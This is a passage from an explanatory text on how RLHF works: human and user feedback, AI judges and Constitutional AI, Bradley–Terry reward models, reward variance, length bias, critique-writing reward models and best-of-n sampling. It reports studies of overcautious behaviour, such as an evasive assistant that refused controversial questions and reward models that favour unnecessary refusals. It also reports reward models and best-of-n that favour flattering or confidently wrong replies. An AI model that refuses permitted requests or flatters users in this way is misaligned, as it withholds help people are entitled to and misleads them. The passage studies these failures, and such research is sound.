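| Raters | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | About 30 regular workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, plus a larger occasional group |
| Selection | A screening test, including agreement with researchers | Mainly spot checks of the workers' own writing |
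| Source of the prompt | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The rater, during a live chat |
| Replies judged together | Four to nine, ranked | Two at each turn |
| Main criterion in training | Helpfulness to the user | The more helpful and honest reply or, in a separate task, the more harmful one |
| Reported agreement | 72.6 per cent between raters | About 63 per cent between raters and researchers |

InstructGPT contractors gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the replies, with ties allowed. They had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer wanted, without knowing how the customer would use the reply.

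OpenAI's instructions asked for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished InstructGPT models. The researchers also suspect that the models tended to hedge partly because raters had been told to reward humility about what a model knows. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

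At Anthropic the rater was also the user. A worker wrote a message, read two replies and marked which was better and by how much, and the chat continued from the chosen reply. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the researchers discarded those in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference. They selected their regular workers for interesting, well-written conversations, guessing that these workers would also judge well. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but gave some guidance in a page of examples. In one, about introducing a new dog to a cat, they marked down a reply in which the assistant claimed to have a son who was good with animals.

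The agreement rates in the table are well short of perfect, given that two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time. They also measure different things, because Anthropic's figure compares workers with researchers. A second group of OpenAI contractors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, more than the screened group did. Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so the scores were a poor guide to the quality of their conversations.

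Stiennon and colleagues saw the same effect in their summarisation project. The researchers themselves agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons.

A simple calculation shows what a second and third opinion can add. Suppose every pair has one better reply and each rater independently finds it with probability 0.83. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

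$$0.83^2+0.17^2\approx 0.72$$

This matches the 72 per cent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found among their raters. A majority of three such raters would be right 92 per cent of the time and would agree with a fourth person about 78 per cent of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent, close to the predicted 78. However, "right" here means only that an answer fits the standard all the raters share. If they all mistook confidence for accuracy, adding raters would make that mistake more consistent.

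To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most InstructGPT comparisons, so it could not average out individual raters' mistakes or see which prompts raters disagreed on.

Narrower questions can also raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, while those who gave one overall preference agreed 62 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement over which reply is better is therefore about how much each quality should count. When raters give only an overall preference, each rater makes that decision instead of the developer.

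### Users

Users of a finished chatbot also judge its replies, without pay and usually without instructions. They do this most directly by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Each click rates only one reply, so a developer who wants a comparison needs a second reply to the same prompt. Few conversations include a click, and delighted or annoyed users are probably more likely to click.

An edit is more informative because it contains both a rejected reply and a better one. Bai, Jones and colleagues let some of their paid workers rewrite a model's reply, then stored the new version as preferred to the original. Users produce similar pairs when they correct a draft, although they may edit it because their plans have changed.

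The most plentiful signal is the user's next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) made training data from such messages in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and language models. They first had the language model gpt-oss-120b sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82 per cent expressed no clear view of the previous reply, 17 per cent were negative, often pointing out an error, and only 1 per cent were positive.

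Such a dataset would contain almost no praise. The researchers therefore had the model sort messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, "positive engagement" and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement covers relevant follow-up questions, which they took as a sign that the user valued the reply. They also relabelled as positive about 12,000 neutral messages that were close to a positive one in both position and meaning. After dropping the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 replies, each with a score from 1 to 4.

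Users also complain when a chatbot rightly declines a request. The language model found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3 per cent of the final dataset. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model with and without the corrections and tested it on pairs of replies. When the better reply was a refusal, the model chose it 90.4 per cent of the time with the corrections and 28.5 per cent without them. When the better reply helped with a harmless request, the corrections lowered the model's accuracy from 97 to 72 per cent. The corrections therefore seem to have made the model rate refusals more highly in general, including unnecessary ones.

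Peng and colleagues' larger model, with 8 billion parameters, did as well as conventional reward models on some tests and worse on others. On RewardBench, a widely used test, seven of the eight conventional models scored higher. But it scored 69.7 per cent on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with a more attractive style, and the best conventional model scored 62.8. Peng and colleagues attribute this to users who complain about long, wrong answers. A user who has to run the code or follow the recipe in a reply learns things about it that a paid rater may not. Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

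People ask follow-up questions after confusing or incomplete answers as well as after good ones. If the label for positive engagement counts these questions as approval, training on the score could favour replies that prolong a conversation over replies that resolve the user's question.

### AI judges

Language models can also compare replies. Anthropic developed an early version of this method for harmful requests, partly because training on human judgements had produced an evasive assistant. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour and then chosen the more harmful of two replies. Their choices taught the assistant what to avoid but not how to respond well, and refusing to engage always counted as harmless. The assistant therefore often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation.

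In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. People still judged helpfulness.

The first stage produced demonstrations. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. One was a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The software then prompted the model to criticise its reply under one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and to rewrite it accordingly. The rewritten wifi reply called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting.

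The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did almost as well when asked to rewrite a reply without criticizing it first. The researchers kept the criticisms because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They then fine-tuned a base model on all the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage produced comparisons:

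1. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt.
2. The software showed both replies to a judge, usually a base model, as options A and B, together with one of 16 principles for comparing them. One principle asked which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.
3. The software read the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two options and rescaled them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.42 for A and 0.18 for B would become 0.7 and 0.3.
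4. The researchers combined these 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and optimised the assistant against it.

These labels are probabilities, so they record how strongly the judge favoured a reply, while a human choice records only the winner. Training worked much better with these probabilities than with the same values rounded to 0 or 1. In another version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Its probabilities were then usually close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

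Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the AI and human judges had not worked from the same instructions. The human judgements came from the earlier project, where researchers had not told workers to mark down evasion. In the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to choose a reply that explained the assistant's objections over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from better instructions.

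With written principles, developers can change those instructions easily. When the assistant became too harsh or accusing, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage such replies, and its behaviour seemed to improve. With human raters, they would have needed to collect new judgements. The principles are also short enough for anyone to read, whereas tens of thousands of human choices are hard to summarise. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues say they picked their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group of people should revise them.

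A single model makes all the AI judgements, so if it misses a certain kind of harm, it is likely to do so throughout the data. Drawing a different principle for each comparison does not remove this risk, because the same model applies every principle.

### Rubrics and published rules

A rubric gives the judge a checklist instead of one general question. For a reply to someone worried about debt, a developer might award three points for calculating the interest correctly, two for mentioning free debt advice and one for not blaming the person. The judge marks each item, and software adds up the points. A reply that mentions free advice and doesn't blame the person, but gets the interest wrong, scores 3 out of 6. The developer has already decided that the arithmetic matters more than the tone, so the judge doesn't have to.

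The higher agreement in *Safe RLHF* suggests that separate questions help, but judges may not answer each one independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a reply that belonged to a different prompt. This should have lowered its rating for relevance but not for accuracy, since the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. But raters also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these misplaced replies. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then affects how they rate every item on the list. The study tested only people, and an AI judge could do better or worse.

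Developers also publish longer documents about how their models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's current constitution. A developer can give an AI judge a relevant passage from such a document, just as Anthropic used single principles in 2022, or turn the passage into rubric items. Because the documents are public, outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated aims. They would need to see the AI judge's judgements to know what it does when two passages conflict.

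### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues measured how much accuracy counts in an overall judgement. One group of crowdworkers marked replies for ten kinds of error, and another gave the same replies an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Making factual errors and misrepresenting information in the prompt each lowered it much less.

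In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively. They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive replies. They thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

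The researchers' checks are not a perfect standard, and the models date from 2023, but the result shows how this kind of judgement can reward the wrong trait. Assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68. This may be because good replies tend to be assertive, but a reward model trained on such scores can learn to reward confidence as well as quality. Raters' preference for replies that agree with the user creates a similar problem.

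### Whose preferences count

A small group of raters can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and none was 65 or older. Of the 28 regular Anthropic workers who answered a similar survey, none was over 54.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with the American public. They gave the models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls and scored how closely the probabilities of the models' answers matched the responses of 60 demographic groups, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score depends on how far apart answers are on the scale, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". Suppose a question has four options, half the public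 chooses the first and half the second, and the model always chooses the first. Half of the model's probability would have to move one step out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

Relative to other groups, models trained with human feedback matched liberal, educated and wealthy people better than base models did. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for its match with very conservative Americans and 0.774 for its match with liberals. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.721, so it matched both groups less well, and the drop was larger for very conservative Americans. It also tended to give a single dominant answer where real groups were divided, and its answers implied an approval rating of over 99 per cent for Joe Biden.

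These scores describe only the models' answers, so they don't show that raters caused the change. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, its customers supplied most of the prompts, and many of its contractors lived outside the United States. Every model Santurkar and colleagues tested, including base models never trained on raters' judgements, represented people aged 65 and over poorly. Recruiting older raters might help, but it would leave the gap in the base model's training text.

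### Shared working conditions

Raters' working conditions may also affect their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress could change which replies a rater prefers. Raters who share an employer, a workload and a stream of distressing material might then shift their preferences in the same direction.

Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a warm reply and a blunt one, while 70 per cent of strained raters prefer the warm one. If strained raters make 60 per cent of the judgements, the warm reply wins 62 per cent of the time. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions makes the 62 per cent estimate more precise but does not move it towards the rested raters' 50 per cent.

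A manager who checked only how often raters agree might even conclude that the quality of this data had improved. Two rested raters would agree 50 per cent of the time and two strained raters 58 per cent. If the raters who judge the same pair of replies are always in the same state, average agreement rises to about 55 per cent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have not measured such a change. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less is known about people who rank chatbot replies. The same workers may do both jobs, so stress from one could carry over to the other. Outsiders can't easily check this because public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater had read earlier. An employer could test the idea by giving the same raters the same kinds of comparison in random order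 at the start and end of a work shift.

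## The reward model: turning judgements into a score

The reward model must learn from raters' choices how to score every reply the policy generates, including replies nobody has judged. Developers usually train it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items that people compare two at a time.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is good, and the plan is weak. Reply A frankly explains why the plan will probably lose money. Reply B flatters the user and encourages them to start at once. Reply C evades the question by saying that success depends on many factors. A hundred raters compare A with B, and 73 prefer B. Another hundred compare A with C, and 73 prefer A.

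Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength $p$ and assumed that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. As Lambert explains, writing each strength as $e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative, which suits the output of a neural network. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ leaves only the difference between the two scores:

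$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. In the example, the odds of a rater preferring B to A are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. B must therefore score 1 more than A, and A must score 1 more than C. If C scores 0, A scores 1 and B scores 2.

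These scores also predict the result of a comparison nobody has made. B scores 2 points higher than C, so about 88 of 100 raters should prefer B.

The prediction could be wrong. Suppose only 60 of 100 raters choose B over C, perhaps because the praise seems reckless next to a cautious reply. No set of three scores can reproduce 73, 73 and 60. The best fit spaces the scores about 0.46 apart and predicts 61, 61 and 72, missing all three results. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry model as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

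### Training the network

A reward model is a language model with a single number as its output. It processes the prompt and the reply, and its top layer produces a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, at the token that ends the reply. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write the score for prompt $x$ and reply $y$ as:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{h}_{[x,y]}\mathbf{W}_r$$

$\mathbf{W}_r$ contains one weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$. The network multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training usually adjusts the whole language model as well as these weights.

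For each comparison, the network scores the preferred reply, $y_w$, and the rejected one, $y_l$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If a rater prefers B to A, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when B's score is 1 higher, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower.

Each vote for B widens B's lead by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma$, and each vote for A narrows it by an amount proportional to $\sigma$. With 73 votes for B and 27 for A, these balance when $73(1-\sigma)=27\sigma$, which gives $\sigma=0.73$ and a lead of 1. The average loss at that point is still 0.58, because no pair of scores can fit every vote when the raters disagree.

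Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of one pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one, and when the only vote is for B, increasing B's lead always reduces the loss. The network can learn how raters are split only by treating similar pairs alike. If it goes through the data too many times, it may memorise individual choices instead, so developers have usually trained reward models for a single pass. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found this rule too strict, as eight of its 18 best reward models were trained for two passes.

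Developers have adapted the loss to use more detailed judgements. For Llama 2, Meta included the strength of a rater's preference in the loss. If the better reply had a rating of 5 and the worse one a rating of 2, the loss subtracted a margin of 3 from the score difference, which pushed the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. OpenAI divided the InstructGPT loss by the number of pairs from each prompt, so that a prompt with nine ranked replies, and therefore 36 pairs, did not dominate training.

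### Information missing from the score

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to the scores of all three replies would leave every prediction unchanged, so B's score of 2 does not mean that B is good. Raters might dislike all three replies and dislike B least. Raters compare only replies to the same prompt, so the loss provides no common scale across prompts, and a score of 2 for business advice need not indicate the same quality as a score of 2 for a poem.

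The score also doesn't show why 73 of 100 raters chose B. Every rater might mildly prefer B and choose it 73 per cent of the time, or 73 raters might always want encouragement and 27 always want the truth. Both groups would produce the same votes, and therefore the same scores. If a chatbot always sends B, everyone in the first group gets a reply they slightly prefer, but 27 people in the second get one they consistently reject. The score also leaves out how much is at stake for each person, such as whether the user is about to invest their savings.

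A single number also combines every quality that influenced the raters. Huo and colleagues used an existing reward model to score two replies to a question about the function of mitochondria. A short, correct reply scored 1.23, and a long reply that confused mitochondria with the cell's protein-making machinery scored −0.92. The model ranked the replies correctly, but the difference in scores could reflect accuracy, brevity or both. Similarly, B could have outscored A because of its warmth or its confident wording, since a reward model learns raters' biases along with their standards.

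### Accuracy on new comparisons

A reward model is usually tested on comparisons that it did not train on. Its accuracy is the share in which it gives the better reply the higher score. Disagreement among raters limits this accuracy. Even perfectly fitted scores for A and B would match a randomly chosen rater only 73 per cent of the time. Benchmark designers therefore look for comparisons with a clearer right answer.

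*RewardBench* (2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, made of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected reply. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the benchmark's hardest chat examples emphasise prompts for which the better reply is less sycophantic or openly refuses, much like the choice between A and B. Reward models soon scored highly on RewardBench, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF.

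RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unreleased messages from real users. In most of the test, a reward model must score one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. A model that scored the good reply above any given bad one 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would score it above all three 73 per cent of the time.

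The table gives scores for the leading reward model in the 2025 study and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

| What the replies test | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
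| Safety, including appropriate refusals | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties between equally correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Skywork score was still the highest among the earlier systems that *Skill-RM* (June 2026) used for comparison. The best rubric-based system in that group scored 82.3.

The test of ties measures the size of score differences as well as their order. A request to name a colour of the rainbow, for example, has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scored 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0, both correct answers would outscore the wrong one, but training on these scores would mainly teach the policy to say "red".

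Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question in several standard tests and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

The benchmark was much less informative about training with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. Malik and colleagues tried 17 reward models. The weakest gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some with higher scores barely improved the policy because they came from a different line of models than the policy. The researchers advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe on their own model, since the finished reward model may not suit their policy.

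### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on the distance between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this distance by the reward variance. For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, it is the average squared distance between a reply's score and the policy's mean score, $\bar r$:

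$$\mathrm{Var}=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)^2$$

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to favour a frank reply, then an evasive one, then a flattering one, and gibberish last. The chatbot currently writes each of the first three a third of the time and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the replies as follows.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
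| A, frank | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, evasive | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| B, flattering | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Gibberish | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.17 |

The first reward model is perfectly accurate, but it uses almost its whole range to separate gibberish from sensible text. At the start of training, the policy moves towards a reply at a rate proportional to the reply's probability times the gap between its score and the mean score. For the frank reply, that gap is 0.01 under the first reward model and 0.50 under the second. The second therefore moves the policy towards frankness 50 times as fast at first, even though it wrongly scores flattery above evasion.

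Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training however accurate the scores are. Their lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises the limit tenfold. The proof assumes that the algorithm uses exact updates, and the comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible reply. Their experiments on ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a reward model with high variance produced better results than training on the true reward.

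High variance in the scores helps only when better responses generally score higher. If the reward model scores flattery far above frankness, the language model learns flattery faster, and training heavily on a mistaken score leads to overoptimisation.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy wrote only slightly different versions of the frank reply, the second reward model might score them all near 1 and provide little guidance. This could be one reason PPO gave poor results with reward models from a different line. It also means a leaderboard can't identify one reward model that is best for every policy.

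### Length and polished style

Length is an obvious shortcut for a reward model. Suppose raters choose the longer reply in 60 per cent of pairs, often rightly, because it covers more. The model can then lower its loss by scoring the longer reply about 0.4 higher, regardless of content. This rule helps a little with every prompt, whereas learning to spot an error in a business plan helps with only a few.

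The shortcut gives the wrong result when a reply is long for no good reason. If the score rises by 0.4 for every 100 words, adding 250 words of padding to the frank reply raises its score from 1 to 2, level with the flattering reply, even though raters might like the padded version less.

RM-Bench pairs a correct reply with a wrong one and has three versions. The correct reply is more polished in the easy version, the two match in style in the normal version, and the wrong reply is more polished in the hard version. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes the variations as covering length, formatting and style.

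*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9 per cent on the easy version of RM-Bench, 71.9 on the normal one and 42.1 on the hard one, where random guessing would score about 50. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97.0, 95.0 and 86.5, and a version trained on 40 million comparisons scored 97.6, 96.9 and 93.5. The weakness is therefore not inevitable, and the smaller model was less prone to it. However, RM-Bench scores combine the effects of length and formatting, so they don't show how much of the older model's failure came from length alone.

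### What a reward model inherits

The reward model starts with the weights of an existing language model and keeps many of that model's strengths. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting points on the same sets of comparisons. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that is good at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama-based ones ten times their size. Earlier post-training also made a difference, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a base model but produced reward models with different strengths.

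Huo and colleagues looked for such inherited information inside the network. They kept the reward model's weights fixed and trained a small classifier to predict a quality of the reply from $\mathbf{h}$, the list of numbers behind the score. With RM-Mistral-7B, the classifier identified correct replies 74.5 per cent of the time and verbose ones 81.2 per cent. With the ordinary Mistral chat model, the figures were 62.5 and 72.0 per cent. Much of the information was there before training on comparisons began. This test can't show how much the score depends on this information, because a network can encode a reply's length without giving it much weight in the score.

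These findings concern skills and recognisable qualities, but values could carry over in the same way. Training on comparisons changes the starting model's weights only in ways that help it predict the raters' choices. If the raters never judge replies about retirement, for example, the scores on that subject will depend mostly on what the starting model had already learned. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested represented older people poorly, and a reward model could inherit that gap.

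To isolate inherited values, researchers could train reward models from different base models on identical comparisons, then test them on value questions the comparisons did not cover. If the training runs were otherwise alike, consistent differences would have to come from the base models.

### Reward models that write a critique

A generative reward model writes an assessment of the replies before it names the better one or rates them. For the business plan, it might write that reply B doesn't address the plan's losses and then choose reply A. Writing the assessment lets the model work through a calculation or check a list of requirements, but it takes far more computation than producing one number.

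The results depend on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than Skywork-Reward-V2 on mathematics in RewardBench 2, but 18 points lower on staying on topic. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found a similar split with a judge that used learned checklists. The judge scored 81.9 on precise instructions, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork reward model, but 72.4 on safety, compared with the Skywork model's 96.7. Asking the judge to write its own checklist reduced its average across three benchmarks from 87.0 to 78.5, so criteria written without guidance can be worse than an overall impression.

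Developers often train these models by rewarding a correct choice between two replies, but a model can make the correct choice for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model chose the better answer, but it praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human reviewer had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

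Wang and colleagues compared the critiques that models wrote to explain their choices with critiques written by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about replies. In mathematics, by contrast, right answers rarely came from wrong reasoning, because there are too many possible answers for guessing to work often. The figures for critiques may be too high, because the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, and people can have different good reasons for the same choice.

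Their remedy uses the human critiques in training. The reward model gets 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the choice is right and its critique makes the same main points as the human's. Another language model compares the critiques. In a check on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49 per cent of the time when asked directly, but 86 per cent of the time when it compared the main points with those of a human critique. Because few datasets contain human critiques, a second reward model learns to predict the bonus for data without them.

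Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail in each critique. They use 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 have human critiques. One model learns from those critiques to write a checklist of points that a good assessment should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's score is:

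$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

For the business plan, the checklist might contain three points: the plan loses money on every sale, B hides this, and A suggests a higher price. A critique that covers the first two and omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.80. One that covers the first two and gets the third wrong scores 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. If the model makes the wrong choice in every attempt at a comparison, the software also shows it which points it missed or misstated and has it try again, without revealing the right choice.

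Li and colleagues tested several training methods on seven benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, the average score was 65.9 for rewarding choices alone, 66.3 for their rerun of Wang and colleagues' method and 69.2 for their own method. With Gemma3-12B, the averages were 67.4, 67.2 and 70.3. Wang and colleagues had reported a consistent gain over rewarding choices alone, but the rerun showed almost no improvement. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because Li and colleagues had a competing method and used different starting models.

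The new method also improved the explanations. Of the Gemma model's right choices, 17 per cent came with unreliable critiques, compared with 26 per cent when the researchers removed the reward for good critiques. But language models wrote the reference checklists and evaluated the critiques, so people's written reasons affected the result only through a language model's interpretation of them.

### Unfinished replies and long conversations

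A standard reward model is trained to score complete replies. Its network also produces a number after every earlier token, but the training loss doesn't include those numbers. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven standard reward models on the first half of each reply. The models identified the half that came from the better reply 48 to 60 per cent of the time, and identified the better complete reply 84 to 94 per cent of the time.

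He added two terms to the loss. One pulls the number at each token towards the final score, and the other discourages sudden jumps between neighbouring tokens. With these terms, the largest model's accuracy on half-replies rose from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent, while its accuracy on complete replies barely changed. The half-replies had therefore already contained useful evidence. In one example, a model listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. The new reward model's score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

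The number at each token is a forecast of the final score. It depends on how replies in the training data usually continue, so a poor opening can get a high forecast if replies that start that way tend to improve. A forecast for a conversation would also depend on what the user says next.

Long conversations are harder to score because the best next reply may depend on something said weeks earlier. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Each course has six sessions, and some are simulated. For nearly 14,000 points in these courses, the reward model receives a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchange. It must score the original counsellor's reply above replies that language models wrote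 to be subtly harmful. The harms are based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope.

Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs, and their majority choice matched the benchmark's answer 96 per cent of the time. The best reward model chose correctly in 86.5 per cent of pairs, but it picked the counsellor's reply over four rivals only 67.0 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that tests on pairs overstate how reliable reward models are. Some fall is inevitable, because the model must get four comparisons right instead of one. If errors were independent, a model with 86.5 per cent accuracy on pairs would pick the counsellor's reply over four rivals only 56 per cent of the time.

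A high score on short, general questions did not guarantee good judgement in counselling. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, came 14th of 16 on the counselling benchmark. It scored 73.1 per cent on pairs and 45.6 per cent against four rivals.

Six of the better models detected misconduct by the therapist, such as judging or belittling the client, more reliably than harmful effects of treatment, such as growing problems or fading motivation. On pairs of replies, they averaged 85.8 per cent accuracy when the bad reply showed misconduct and 79.4 per cent when it reflected harmful effects. Belittling is visible in a single sentence, but a reply that slowly discourages someone can look harmless by itself.

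Asking a judge to reason step by step often made its judgements worse. It reduced GPT-4o mini's success against four rivals from 62.7 to 57.8 per cent, and a small Llama model's accuracy on pairs from 65.1 to 50.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. Giving the judges relevant material about the therapy helped all three models tested, and raised GPT-4o mini's success rate to 65.8 per cent. A lack of knowledge about counselling seems to have limited these judges more than a lack of reasoning steps.

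PRMB can't show whether a high-scoring reply would help a client. The counsellors' replies and the harmful replies came from different sources, so a reward model might do well partly by recognising writing style. The benchmark includes the history of the therapy but tests judgements of only one reply at a time. To score a whole course of treatment, a developer would need to know how the client fared afterwards, then work out which of several hundred replies had affected the outcome.

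## Using the score to change what the system says

A reward model only produces numbers. Developers can use them to choose among replies the language model has already written, or to adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n requires no further training. The software generates n replies to the user's message, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

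In the earlier example, a user asks whether a weak business plan is good. Suppose the SFT model, which serves as the reference model, writes the frank reply A 50 per cent of the time, the flattering reply B 30 per cent and the evasive reply C 20 per cent. The reward model scores A at 1, B at 2 and C at 0. If the system draws four replies and returns the one with the highest score, the user gets B whenever it appears among the four. The chance that it doesn't appear is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the share of users who receive flattery rises from 30 to 76 per cent without any change to the model's weights.

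Researchers usually describe how far best-of-n departs from the reference model with this formula:

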